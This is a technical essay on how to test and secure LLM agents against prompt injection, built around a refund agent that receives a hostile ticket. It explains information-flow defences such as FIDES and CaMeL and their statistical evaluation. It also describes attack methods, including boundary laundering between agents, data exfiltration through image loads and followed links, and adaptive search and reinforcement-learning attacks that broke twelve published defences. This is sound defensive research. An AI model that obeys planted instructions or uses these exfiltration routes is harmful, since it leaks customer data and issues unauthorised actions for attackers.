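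The simplest deterministic control blocks a route by which data can leave the system. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. An injected instruction can still mislead the model, but the model has fewer ways to send data out. The refund agent has to email customers, so it needs a finer control that depends on what it is sending and why.

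### FIDES checks labels before each tool call

Information-flow control is one way to enforce limits outside the model. A program labels data by trust and secrecy, keeps the labels attached as it uses the data, and blocks actions not allowed for data with those labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that applies this method to agents.

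1. Each tool attaches two labels to the data it returns. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it.
2. When the program combines data, the result gets the stricter labels. One untrusted part makes the whole untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the whole.
3. The model's output gets the combined labels of everything in its input, because the program can't tell which parts influenced it.
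4. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. One basic policy allows consequential actions only when the call and its arguments are trusted. Another allows information to go only to people who may read it.

The refund agent begins by reading a ticket, so with these steps alone, everything it did afterwards would be untrusted and the policy would block every refund. FIDES avoids this by storing the untrusted text in a variable and showing only the variable's name to the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without seeing the text, or have a quarantined model read it. The quarantined model has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable.

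With ticket 4128, the planner could ask the quarantined model whether the customer is complaining about a broken item and accept only yes or no. The shop's policy could let the planner see that answer and still issue a refund, since a yes or no is unlikely to carry an attacker's instructions. The "audit" paragraph would never enter the planner's input. If the planner opened the whole ticket instead, its context would become untrusted and the policy would block the refund. The second policy would block an email that sent customer records to an outside address.

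#### The FIDES guarantee

The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers less than this description might suggest. If two sets of data look the same to an outsider, they must still look the same to that outsider after any sequence of steps the agent could carry out is applied to both. So the agent can't copy a secret into a place the outsider can see.

The guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from which steps the agent took. If the refund agent contacts the courier only about orders over €500, the courier learns something about the price even though no message mentions it. A stronger property, non-interference, would prevent this. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive because it would essentially stop the agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after reading a secret. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) credit FIDES with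 a non-interference theorem, but Costa and colleagues claim only explicit secrecy for it.

The proof treats the model as deterministic and does not cover side channels such as timing. The design also depends on the labels being right, and on the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions being trustworthy. The shop can't assume this of its tool descriptions, because a courier company writes the one for the tracking tool. The shop would have to review that description and keep a fixed copy.

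Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, so hiding data stopped most of the attacks. With the checks on, AgentDojo recorded three successes, which they attributed on inspection to scoring errors or to actions that the policy permits. However, they labeled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, and a real development team has no list of the fields that attackers will use.

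### CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich also presented in 2025, commits the agent to a plan before it reads any untrusted data. Like FIDES, it builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use separate models for planning and reading. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, the planning model receives only the trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which an interpreter runs. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model and stores the answer as a variable. Each variable records where its value came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks those records against a policy before each tool call.

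For the refund agent, the plan might look like this:

```
ticket = read_ticket(current_ticket)
order  = query_order(current_order)
broken = ask_reader("Is the item broken? Yes or no", ticket)
if broken:
    refund(order, order.price)
email(order.customer, standard_reply)
```

Nothing in ticket 4128 can add a line that fetches all orders or writes to an outside address. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls must follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can still decide which of the plan's existing branches runs, so an attacker who persuades the quarantined model to answer yes gets €40.

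Control-flow integrity doesn't restrict the values that pass through the plan, so CaMeL also needs data policies. If the plan took the recipient's address from the ticket, the attacker could redirect the email without changing the plan's steps. A policy on who may read the order would block that email.

The guarantee also depends on whose request the planner receives. CaMeL suits a personal assistant, whose user can be trusted, but the person who writes to the refund agent may be the attacker. The planner must therefore take a standing instruction from the shop and treat the ticket as data. If a developer passed the ticket to the planner as the user's request, CaMeL could write a plan to steal the customer list and follow it exactly.

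### Weaknesses found in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that several CaMeL agents can be insecure together even if each is secure alone. They built a system in which a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information on job applicants, summarised it, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents followed their plans, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The notification agent's planner read the planted instruction and planned an extra email to an outside address.

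The same thing could happen at the shop if a separate agent handled customer emails and the refund agent sent that agent a request containing a summary of the ticket. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their remedy gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

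They tested the remedy on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the two channels. All the attacks that succeeded against individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. Success rates varied widely between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. The experiments used no data policies, so they tested only whether attackers could change the plan.

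Garby and colleagues found gaps inside a single CaMeL agent, where the interpreter can lose track of a label. They propose LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and give computer-checked proofs that every program written in it satisfies a form of non-interference. Secret or untrusted data can affect whether a program finishes, but not the protected part of its results, whatever the model outputs.

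Their own agent, written in LLMbda, was attacked in 1,296 runs of AgentDojo's banking tasks and resisted all but two of the attacks. Its planner could "endorse" untrusted data, that is, relabel it as trusted. Endorsement deliberately weakens protection against untrusted data but leaves the guarantee about secrets intact. Testers would want to examine each endorsement, which LLMbda makes easier because each one appears explicitly in the code.

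CaMeLoT addresses rules about order and timing, which CaMeL's labels can't express. It uses temporal logic, a notation for such rules, and adds checks on a plan before it runs. The shop might require that the agent look up an order before refunding it, and that a confirmation eventually follow every refund.

### Replacing the model with a stub

Limits like these should hold whatever the model outputs, so testers can replace the model with a stub, a short program that returns prepared answers. Garby and colleagues' interpreter suits this method because it receives the model's answers as an ordinary input. Their theorems cover every possible set of answers, so they apply to a stub as well as to a live model.

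Permission tests on the tools already send single calls to the dispatcher without a model. A stub that replaces the model runs the whole agent loop, so it also tests limits that depend on what the agent has read so far. The shop needs two kinds of stub.

A hostile stub ignores its input and issues the worst calls the testers can think of. It requests every order, refunds €100 for a €40 kettle, emails the customer list to a stranger, and puts a customer's address in the courier's parcel-number field. The surrounding code must refuse every call. However, FIDES and CaMeL allow a planner that has seen only trusted text to take some consequential actions, so some calls will go through unless a separate rule limits the recipient, the records or the amount.

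Testers replace the planner with an obedient stub, which carries out any instruction it finds in its input. They put an instruction in ticket 4128, preceded by a code word that the stub looks for. If the design keeps the ticket away from the planner, the stub never sees the code word and does nothing unusual. If any part of the program passes the ticket's text to the planner, the stub obeys and the leak shows up on the first run, whereas a real model might ignore the same text a hundred times.

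Like the permission tests, stub tests need few resources, are repeatable, and remain valid when the model changes. But testers can try only a finite number of outputs, so passing the tests is weaker evidence than a proof.

#### Complete mediation

A check is useful only if every consequential action passes through it, a property called complete mediation. FIDES runs its check immediately before the tool runs, which is the right place, but other parts of the program may be able to call the same tools without passing through the check.

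Testers at the shop would list every piece of code that can issue a refund, query the database or send data out, then make the stub use each route. Suppose the mail server is down and the program puts an approved email in a queue. If the job that empties the queue sends whatever is there, a change made to the message after approval will escape the check. The testers would alter a queued message and confirm that the job does not send it. They would also switch off the policy engine and confirm that the tools reject every call, because a check that fails open is easy to miss in normal use.

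Data can leave by routes that don't look like tool calls. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. Opening one of these emails could load an image from an outside server, and the request for the image could carry private data to an attacker. The refund agent's testers should therefore open its emails in an ordinary mail program and record every connection that results.

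#### Label propagation

To test labels, testers put a recognisable untrusted value into the system and follow it. They might type a code word into a delivery note, then have the program copy it, join it to trusted text, summarise it, save it in the agent's notes and load it again in the next run. The label must still be "untrusted" after each step. A trusted price in the same order record should keep its "trusted" label, or the policy will block ordinary refunds.

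Branches are harder, because data can influence a value without ever being copied into it. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could lose a secrecy label in this way, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that trust labels have the same weakness. A test for the refund agent could use this program:

```
hold = True
approved = True
if "urgent" in ticket: hold = False
if hold:               approved = False
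if approved:           refund(order)
```

When the ticket contains "urgent", the third line sets hold to false and labels it untrusted. The assignment in the fourth line then doesn't run, so approved keeps its original value and its trusted label. The ticket's text has determined whether the customer gets a refund, but the label on approved doesn't show this. The testers run the program with and without "urgent" in the ticket, and the label on approved must be "untrusted" both times.

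Tests should also cover the code that restarts the agent after a failure. In CaMeL, an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter retries failed plans. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about it. Garby and colleagues point out that an attacker could repeat this to recover the whole secret. Testing only one attempt at a time would miss this leak.

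#### Non-interference

A non-interference test compares two runs that differ only in their untrusted input and checks that the protected actions are the same in both. Testers can compare the two traces directly if they replace the model with deterministic stubs. With a live model, the runs might differ by chance, so testers would have to compare how often each result occurred over many runs.

A genuine complaint should lead to a refund, so the shop can't require that the ticket have no effect and must decide which effects to allow. In the CaMeL-style plan above, the ticket may affect the protected actions only through the quarantined model's yes or no. The testers replace that model with a stub too, fix its answer, and vary the ticket's contents.

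| Ticket text | Stub's answer | Actions that must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Plain complaint about order 88240 | Yes | Query order 88240, refund €40, email the customer |
| Same complaint with the "audit" paragraph | Yes | Query order 88240, refund €40, email the customer |
| Same complaint with the "audit" paragraph | No | Query order 88240, email the customer |

The first two runs must match exactly. If the second also queries another order or writes to another address, the ticket is influencing the agent by a route the shop didn't allow. A program can easily generate thousands of such pairs. Testers must also choose a test that matches the design's guarantee. FIDES may fail a strict non-interference test and still meet its own guarantee, explicit secrecy, which lets secrets affect which tools the agent calls.

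### What a correct check can still allow

All these tests check the agent against rules that somebody wrote, so an agent can pass them even if the rules are wrong. Willison has collected several examples of such rules. Anthropic's Claude could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned or that appeared on pages it had already opened. A researcher exploited the last permission by building a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and getting Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could send data only to approved domains, but these included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker could have the agent upload files to the attacker's account.

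The shop's agent may write only to "the address on the order", but how safe that rule is depends on who can change the address. If customers can edit it after buying, an attacker who has taken over an account can redirect the reply. The stub tests would still pass, because the agent would be following the rule.

Wrong labels have the same effect. A developer might mark the whole customer table as trusted because it is internal, even though customers write some of its fields. The testers' code word would then arrive labeled "trusted", and the propagation test would pass because the label stayed attached at every step. No test of the program can determine who writes each field, so somebody has to trace each one back to the people who can write to it.

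Some harm can occur without a forbidden action. In the FIDES tests, planted text could make the agent recommend a particular hotel, because the policies didn't cover what the agent wrote to its user. The quarantined model can also give a wrong answer or write a misleading summary. Stub tests can't show how easily an attacker could cause such errors, so testers still have to measure how well the model resists attack.

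## What a passed test proves when runs vary and models change

Suppose the shop rewrites its agent's instructions to make it resist ticket 4128, then sends it 300 hostile tickets, and it resists all of them. If the repair were to ordinary code, rerunning the exploit once and seeing it fail would normally be enough to close the report. The four views first disagree on whether 300 clean runs of an agent count as a pass in the same sense.

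NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* argues that fixed expected results don't suit models, because a model has many acceptable answers to one request and testers cannot list every hostile input. It says testers should instead set bounds on the model's behaviour and check that it stays within them. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes replacing pass and fail with three verdicts, including "inconclusive". People who rely on limits outside the model see less need for this, because a dispatcher that blocks an email to a stranger today will block the same call tomorrow. Much of the disagreement is about how much a series of good results can prove, which can partly be calculated.

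### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that one attack attempt succeeds. If p stays the same and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If testers make n attempts and none succeeds, they can use the same formula to find an upper bound on p, the chance that any one attempt succeeds. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which all n attempts would fail only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n when n is reasonably large.

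The shop's 300 clean runs are compatible with a true attack success rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker who files 100 tickets has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% sure that this chance is no more than 10%, the shop would need more than 2,800 clean runs.

An attacker could realistically make a hundred attempts. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public contest in which teams tried to hijack an email assistant. Before succeeding, teams that got past a text classifier failed an average of 89 times, and those that got past a language model acting as judge failed an average of 506 times. These averages leave out the teams that never succeeded, and the number of failures varied enormously.

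### Why measured rates climb more slowly

In published results, the success rate of repeated attacks rises with the number of attempts, but by less than the formula predicts. The table applies the formula to CAISI's experiment on AgentDojo, the Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5 reported by The Decoder, and VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 without safeguards.

| Model and setting | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Reported success |
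|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five attacker goals | 57% | 25 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

If the 80% in the first row is the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded, about a fifth of cases withstood all 25 attempts. Had every case had a 57% success rate, fewer than one in a billion would have done so, so the rates must differ greatly between cases. For example, an attack that worked 71% of the time for four of the five goals and never for the fifth would average 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. The real rates were presumably less uniform.

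The formula gives too high a result whenever rates differ between cases. Each further attempt adds less than the one before, so using the average rate always gives a result at least as high as calculating each case separately and averaging the results.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports an extreme example. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, ran 13 tasks behind a strict permission check. Attacks succeeded 8% of the time on one attempt, and the calculated rate after ten attempts was still 8%. Retrying didn't help because attacks succeeded every time on one task and never on the other 12. When the only defence was a warning in the prompt, the rate rose from 77% for one attempt to 85% for ten.

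A model's ranking can therefore depend on how many attempts the testers allow. *CWE-bench* (2026) shows this for agents that repair security flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all four attempts on 138 of 250 tasks and in only some attempts on 44. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's single-attempt success rate was 6.6 percentage points lower, but it had mixed results on 92 tasks, so it solved slightly more tasks at least once. Similarly, if attacks on two models succeeded equally often on a single attempt, the model with more mixed results would be more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying.

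The shop should keep the results for each ticket separately, because an average attack success rate of 1% could mean that every hostile ticket works one time in a hundred or that one ticket in a hundred works every time. An attacker who finds a ticket that works every time can keep reusing it.

### What the bound leaves out

*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for banking agents, explains when repeated results can predict new ones. For each task, the attempts must be independent and have the same chance of success, and the configuration must stay fixed. In one of its settings, a Gemini model passed 19 of 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts but passed none of them all eight times, so a single pass there was little evidence that the next attempt would succeed.

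Attempts on a live agent often don't meet those conditions. The refund agent may save a note while handling the first hostile ticket and read it while handling the second. An attacker may reword a ticket after seeing the reply, which raises the chance of success, or resend the same text, which usually helps less than sending a new one. Using measurements from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Aljumaily and colleagues estimated that ten attempts with the best kind of attack would have a 99.6% chance of making the model obey at least once. The estimate fell to 93.6% when one prompt was resent ten times.

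Repetition can also make a tester's sample look larger than it is. Suppose the shop's 300 clean runs came from 30 tickets sent ten times each. If a ticket's wording almost entirely determines the outcome, the shop effectively has 30 observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%.

Even a correctly calculated bound on the attack success rate covers only the kind of attack that the testers sampled. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tried one prepared injection on each of 1,024 browsing tasks, and the injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 0.49% of them. A tester could have correctly reported that the success rate for such prepared injections was very probably below about 1%. But when an automated attacker could revise the text over up to 64 attempts, it succeeded on 65% of the same tasks.

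### What can change while the code stays the same

A result also holds only for the agent that the testers ran. A team can put its own instructions under version control, but many of the other things that shape the agent's behaviour belong to other companies or change as the agent works.

| What changes | How the shop could notice | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Supplier's notice, or a fixed set of tickets run on a schedule | Attacks by every route, and honest tickets |
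| Developer's instructions | Version control | The same |
| Agent's notes | Comparison with the last saved copy | Attacks that start from the current notes |
| Retrieved manuals | Hash of each document | Attacks through changed documents |
| Tool description or behaviour | Hash of the description, and fixed test calls | Attacks through that tool, and its permission tests |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes when the file does. The shop can't rerun the full set of attacks every time a manufacturer corrects a manual, so it would have to review important changes promptly and test a sample of the rest.

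A model's name does not reliably identify the version that is running. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that Google's auto-updated names always point to its latest stable model, and that "deepseek-chat" has referred to several successive versions. Hosts can also run the same model at different numerical precision, which may alter its output, and only one of the seven hosts in the study disclosed the precision. One service in the study identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available. If every supplier did this, a test report could at least identify the exact deployment tested.

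A model's behaviour can change greatly between tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

However, chance variation between runs can look like a change made by the supplier. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, and suggests that the supplier had silently changed its infrastructure. That may be right, but two runs on the same day might also have differed.

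To tell the two apart, testers need to know how often an unchanged agent reaches different outcomes on the same request. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the share of requests on which two consecutive versions reach different outcomes, such as answering or escalating. Testers would run each update on a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. But if an agent refuses a valid refund at random one time in ten, two runs of the same version will differ 18% of the time. A drift score below this background rate is not evidence that an update changed the agent's behavior. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, they measured the background rate and found 2.8% and 7.0%.

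Tools also change over time. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent identical calls to tools on 16 servers that use MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. In ten rounds between 22 and 77 days after the start, the same seven tools gave different responses than at the start, although every server still reported its original version number. Some of these changes could be innocent, since a recommendation service may have new data. But the refund agent would read the new text either way, and checking version numbers would not have revealed the changes.

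Proposals differ on when to retest. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its supplier releases a new model version, until the agent passes validation again. An organization can do this only if it learns of the release. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends running regression tests continuously, because monitors that track errors and delays will miss an agent that has become slightly worse at following instructions. It also warns against changing the model and the prompt together, since nobody could then tell which change caused a new failure.

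### How many runs reveal a small change

Suppose the shop's supplier releases a new model, and the true attack success rate doubles from 1% to 2%. An attacker with 100 tickets would now succeed with a probability of about 87% instead of 63%, so the shop would like to know. The number of runs it needs on each version is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. For a two-sided test at 5% significance, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, so the test detects a real change of this size 80% of the time. The squared term is about 7.85 and the bracket is 0.0295. Dividing their product by 0.01² gives about 2,300 runs per version. Bhardwaj uses a one-sided test, which checks only for deterioration and would need about 1,800 runs per version.

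| Old rate | New rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 1% | 10% | 100 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |

The approximation is rough in the middle rows, where the testers would expect only one to three successes on the old version. Even so, a few hundred runs will probably reveal a collapse in resistance but can easily miss a doubling of a low success rate.

The improvements that developers now report are also small in absolute terms. According to Anthropic's figures, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of the time against Opus 5. A company would need about 6,100 runs of each model to confirm that difference on its own agent.

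To detect a doubling from 1% for each of its four attacker goals separately, the shop would need about 9,200 runs per version. The price depends heavily on the agent. Bhardwaj's experiments cost about three cents a run, and at that rate the shop would pay less than $300. He estimates that a complex agent on a leading model can cost $5 to $15 a run, and at $5 the same test would cost $46,000.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

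Sequential testing reduces the number of runs needed by checking the evidence after each one. Abraham Wald developed it for quality control, and Bhardwaj applies Wald's version, the sequential probability ratio test, to agents. The tester chooses two failure rates, perhaps 1% as acceptable and 2% as unacceptable, and updates a score after each run.

1. The score starts at zero.
2. Each successful attack adds ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.69. Each failed attack subtracts ln(0.99/0.98), or about 0.01.
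3. The tester accepts the agent if the score falls to −1.56 and rejects it if the score reaches 2.77. Otherwise testing continues.

These limits allow a 5% chance of rejecting an agent whose rate is 1% and a 20% chance of accepting one whose rate is 2%. A shop more worried about leaks than about delayed releases would choose stricter limits for acceptance. The test accepts the agent after 154 runs if no attack succeeds, and rejects it within 70 runs if five attacks succeed by then. On average it takes roughly 430 runs when the true rate is 1% and 490 when it is 2%, against about 800 for a test of fixed size. These are all well below 2,300, partly because the shop compares the new version with a fixed limit and doesn't have to allow for uncertainty about the old version's rate.

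A tester can't get the same benefit by watching the results and stopping when they look good, because that raises the chance of a false pass. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a different, Bayesian approach to stopping early, but warns that the results may not be valid if the model changes during the test or if testers choose later cases based on earlier results. A fuzzer chooses its cases that way, so its results don't belong in such a test.

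Bhardwaj's verdicts show when a result is uncertain. Suppose honest customers must get the right answer at least 85% of the time, and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs. The 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the verdict is "inconclusive". With 180 successes in 200 runs, the observed rate is still 90%, but the lower end of the interval is just above 85%, so the agent passes.

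He tested the framework in 7,605 runs with five models and three kinds of agent. Sequential testing reduced the runs per check from 100 to 22. But the pass rate stayed at 100% throughout the comparison, so this reduction was measured only in the easiest case.

The paper claims that ordinary pass/fail testing had 0% power, while "behavioral fingerprinting", which summarises features of a trace such as its length and use of tools, had 86%. The pass rate had not fallen, so the pass/fail tests had no drop to detect, but fingerprinting detected differences in behaviour. A changed fingerprint might be a useful reason to run more attacks, but the experiment does not show that it reveals a loss of security. The paper also claims that analysing stored traces saves 100% of the cost, but traces of the old model cannot show how a new one will respond to a hostile ticket.

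### Replaying a recorded run

Testers can remove the model's variation where it gets in the way. Record-and-replay software saves what the model and its tools returned during one run, then feeds those answers back during a rerun. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) does this at every point where a rerun could diverge, such as a call to the model or a tool. A full replay returns all the saved answers and reproduces the run. In a "cut-point" replay, the tester chooses some points at which new code runs live.

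A simple test of this kind sends the repaired dispatcher the bulk email request saved from ticket 4128. If the test also replayed the mail tool's old response, it would show the email as sent whether or not the developers had fixed the code.

Chawla and Koul tried this on six small incidents, including an oversized refund and a payout to a substituted account. In all six, their tests failed the faulty code and accepted both the repaired code and harmless edits. They then introduced 192 small faults into the repaired tools. The cut-point tests caught 51, and a test that replayed every answer caught none. None of the 141 faults that the cut-point tests missed let the recorded unsafe action through. Of these, 110 made no difference to the tool's decision on the recorded input, and the other 31 affected only details such as a status label.

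The incidents were simple, and a program with fixed answers replaced the model, so the results provide little evidence about long runs with a live model. The 110 faults also show that a test built from a single recording covers a narrow range of cases. A test built from a €900 refund may still pass after somebody raises the limit from €100 to €200, because €900 exceeds both limits.

Replay becomes harder when the new code leads the agent to make a tool call that it did not make before. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that a list of canned responses then has no match for the call, so the tester needs a rule for unmatched calls or a frozen copy of the whole environment. It also distinguishes replay from a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again and both the agent and the tools may behave differently.

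### Release gates

A release gate is a rule that decides whether a new version may go live. Bhardwaj's gate blocks a version if any scenario fails, and withholds a pass while any result is inconclusive. More scenarios mean more false alarms. If the shop tested its 480 attack cases separately at 5% significance, it should expect about 24 false alarms if nothing had changed. Bhardwaj corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence from each case, which takes more runs.

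*AgentDevel* (2026) bases the decision to release a new version on the individual cases that flip from pass to fail, so that improvements elsewhere can't hide a new weakness. This suits security testing, because more polite emails don't make up for a leaked customer list. But when outcomes vary by chance, a single flip is only a reason to rerun the case on both versions.

Some evidence suggests that gates help in practice. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) followed a working multi-agent application and found that its gate detected severe regressions early without delaying releases. The best warning sign was a measure of whether answers included the required evidence. The paper is a single case study of answer quality and recommends replication elsewhere. It is still unknown whether such a gate would detect a rise in successful attacks.

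### Limits that need one test per change

People who favour deterministic controls can accept this arithmetic but argue that it applies only to the model. NVISO agrees that ordinary testing still works for the code around a model, such as authentication, input validation and rate limits. Running the same hostile stub against the dispatcher 300 times shows nothing more than running it once, so the shop needs to repeat the test only when it changes the code.

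The experiment by Aljumaily and colleagues largely supports them. With the strictest check in place, the smaller of their two models proposed the attacker's action in 64% of attacked runs and the larger in 84%. The check let through 1.3% for the smaller model and 7.7% for the larger. Every successful attack came from the same task, in which the attacker wanted a false statement in a report that the agent was allowed to write. The success rate therefore depended on the model only when the agent was permitted to take the action the attacker wanted.

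Their work also shows how a repeatable test can mislead testers. A simple check on tool arguments and a hardened one performed about equally when real models carried out fixed attacks. But of 33 attack variants that used tricks such as misleading web addresses and lists of recipients, the simple check would have admitted 18 and the hardened one 6. A tester who tried only the obvious arguments would have passed both. Running each repeatable test once is enough if there are enough different tests.

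Testing once per code change is also not enough if the shop counts only its own commits, because a new permission, a changed data label or an altered response from the courier's server can each make an old result obsolete. Hardy's compiler became insecure this way when someone gave it a new permission.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Deterministic controls can prevent only harm that requires a call the shop is willing to refuse. The most useful evidence of how much harm that includes would be a large public collection of real incidents with their traces. Investigators could count the incidents in which a rule written beforehand could have blocked the harmful call without blocking legitimate work. If such rules could have prevented nearly all the losses, developers could rely mainly on conventional pass/fail tests of their controls and use attack rates to choose between models.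 If much of the damage came from permitted actions, such as undeserved refunds or false reports, developers would need thousands of live runs and would have to accept an upper bound on the attack rate as the result.

A second study would have to run for months. Researchers could leave an agent's own code and instructions unchanged, attack it every week with both a fixed set of texts and newly written ones, and record every detectable change in the model and the tools. They would also measure how much results vary between runs of the same version, to separate drift from chance. If attack success rates changed only after announced updates, retesting at each update would be a sound rule. If the rates often jumped between announcements, a passed test would be valid only for a limited time, and the study would show roughly how long.

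## Whether resisting known attacks predicts resisting new ones

All 300 hostile tickets in the shop's test were known attacks. If the refund agent ignores ticket 4128 after its developers edit the instructions, they know only that it ignores that ticket. The same demand might still work if it looked like a courier's invoice. For an ordinary bug, testing known attacks would be enough. Once a programmer switches to parameterised queries, for example, the old SQL injection and every rewording of it fail because they all relied on the same flaw.

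Designers of defences have often tested them on fixed collections of attacks to show that they work. Critics think a good score on such a collection is almost no help in predicting whether a defence will resist new attacks. In CAISI's experiment, new attacks succeeded 81% of the time and the best of the known attacks 11%. This supports the critics, but the experiment covered only one model.

### Twelve defences under attack

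Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful material out of a model.

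| Family | Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text in the model's input | Over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds an instruction that a program has optimised against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
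| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on injections | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Classifier that flags suspicious text | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | The same | 94% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Classifier that flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
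| Secret knowledge | MELON | Reruns the agent with a different request and looks for the same tool calls | 95% |

The figures for the filters come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MELON's from tests with Llama 3.3. The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the table doesn't rank them.

Every attack followed the same loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate texts.
2. Score each by sending it to the defended system and rating what happens.
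3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the method of writing candidates, and start again.

The team ran this loop in four ways. The gradient attack used the model's internal calculations to decide which tokens to swap. The team considers such attacks unreliable and tried one only on RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model made five attempts in each of 32 sessions per case and was then trained to favour whatever scored well. In the search attack, one model rewrote the best earlier attempts and another rated the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per case. The fourth attack was a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know whether a defence was active.

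The contrast is clearest for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. AgentDojo's built-in attack succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, but this doesn't help when the injection presents the attacker's goal as a required step in that task. Competition participants also found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

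The full results are less uniform than those two numbers. The 1% came from a model that MetaSecAlign's makers had already trained to resist injections. When Spotlighting was used with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the built-in attack succeeded 28% of the time. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded 47% of the time with Spotlighting, 69% with Sandwiching and 75% with neither. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

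The most informative comparison is between MetaSecAlign and Llama 3.3, the model it was trained from. The training reduced the built-in attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the search attack's only from 100% to 96%, though the median number of queries before the search attack's first success rose from 14 to 37.

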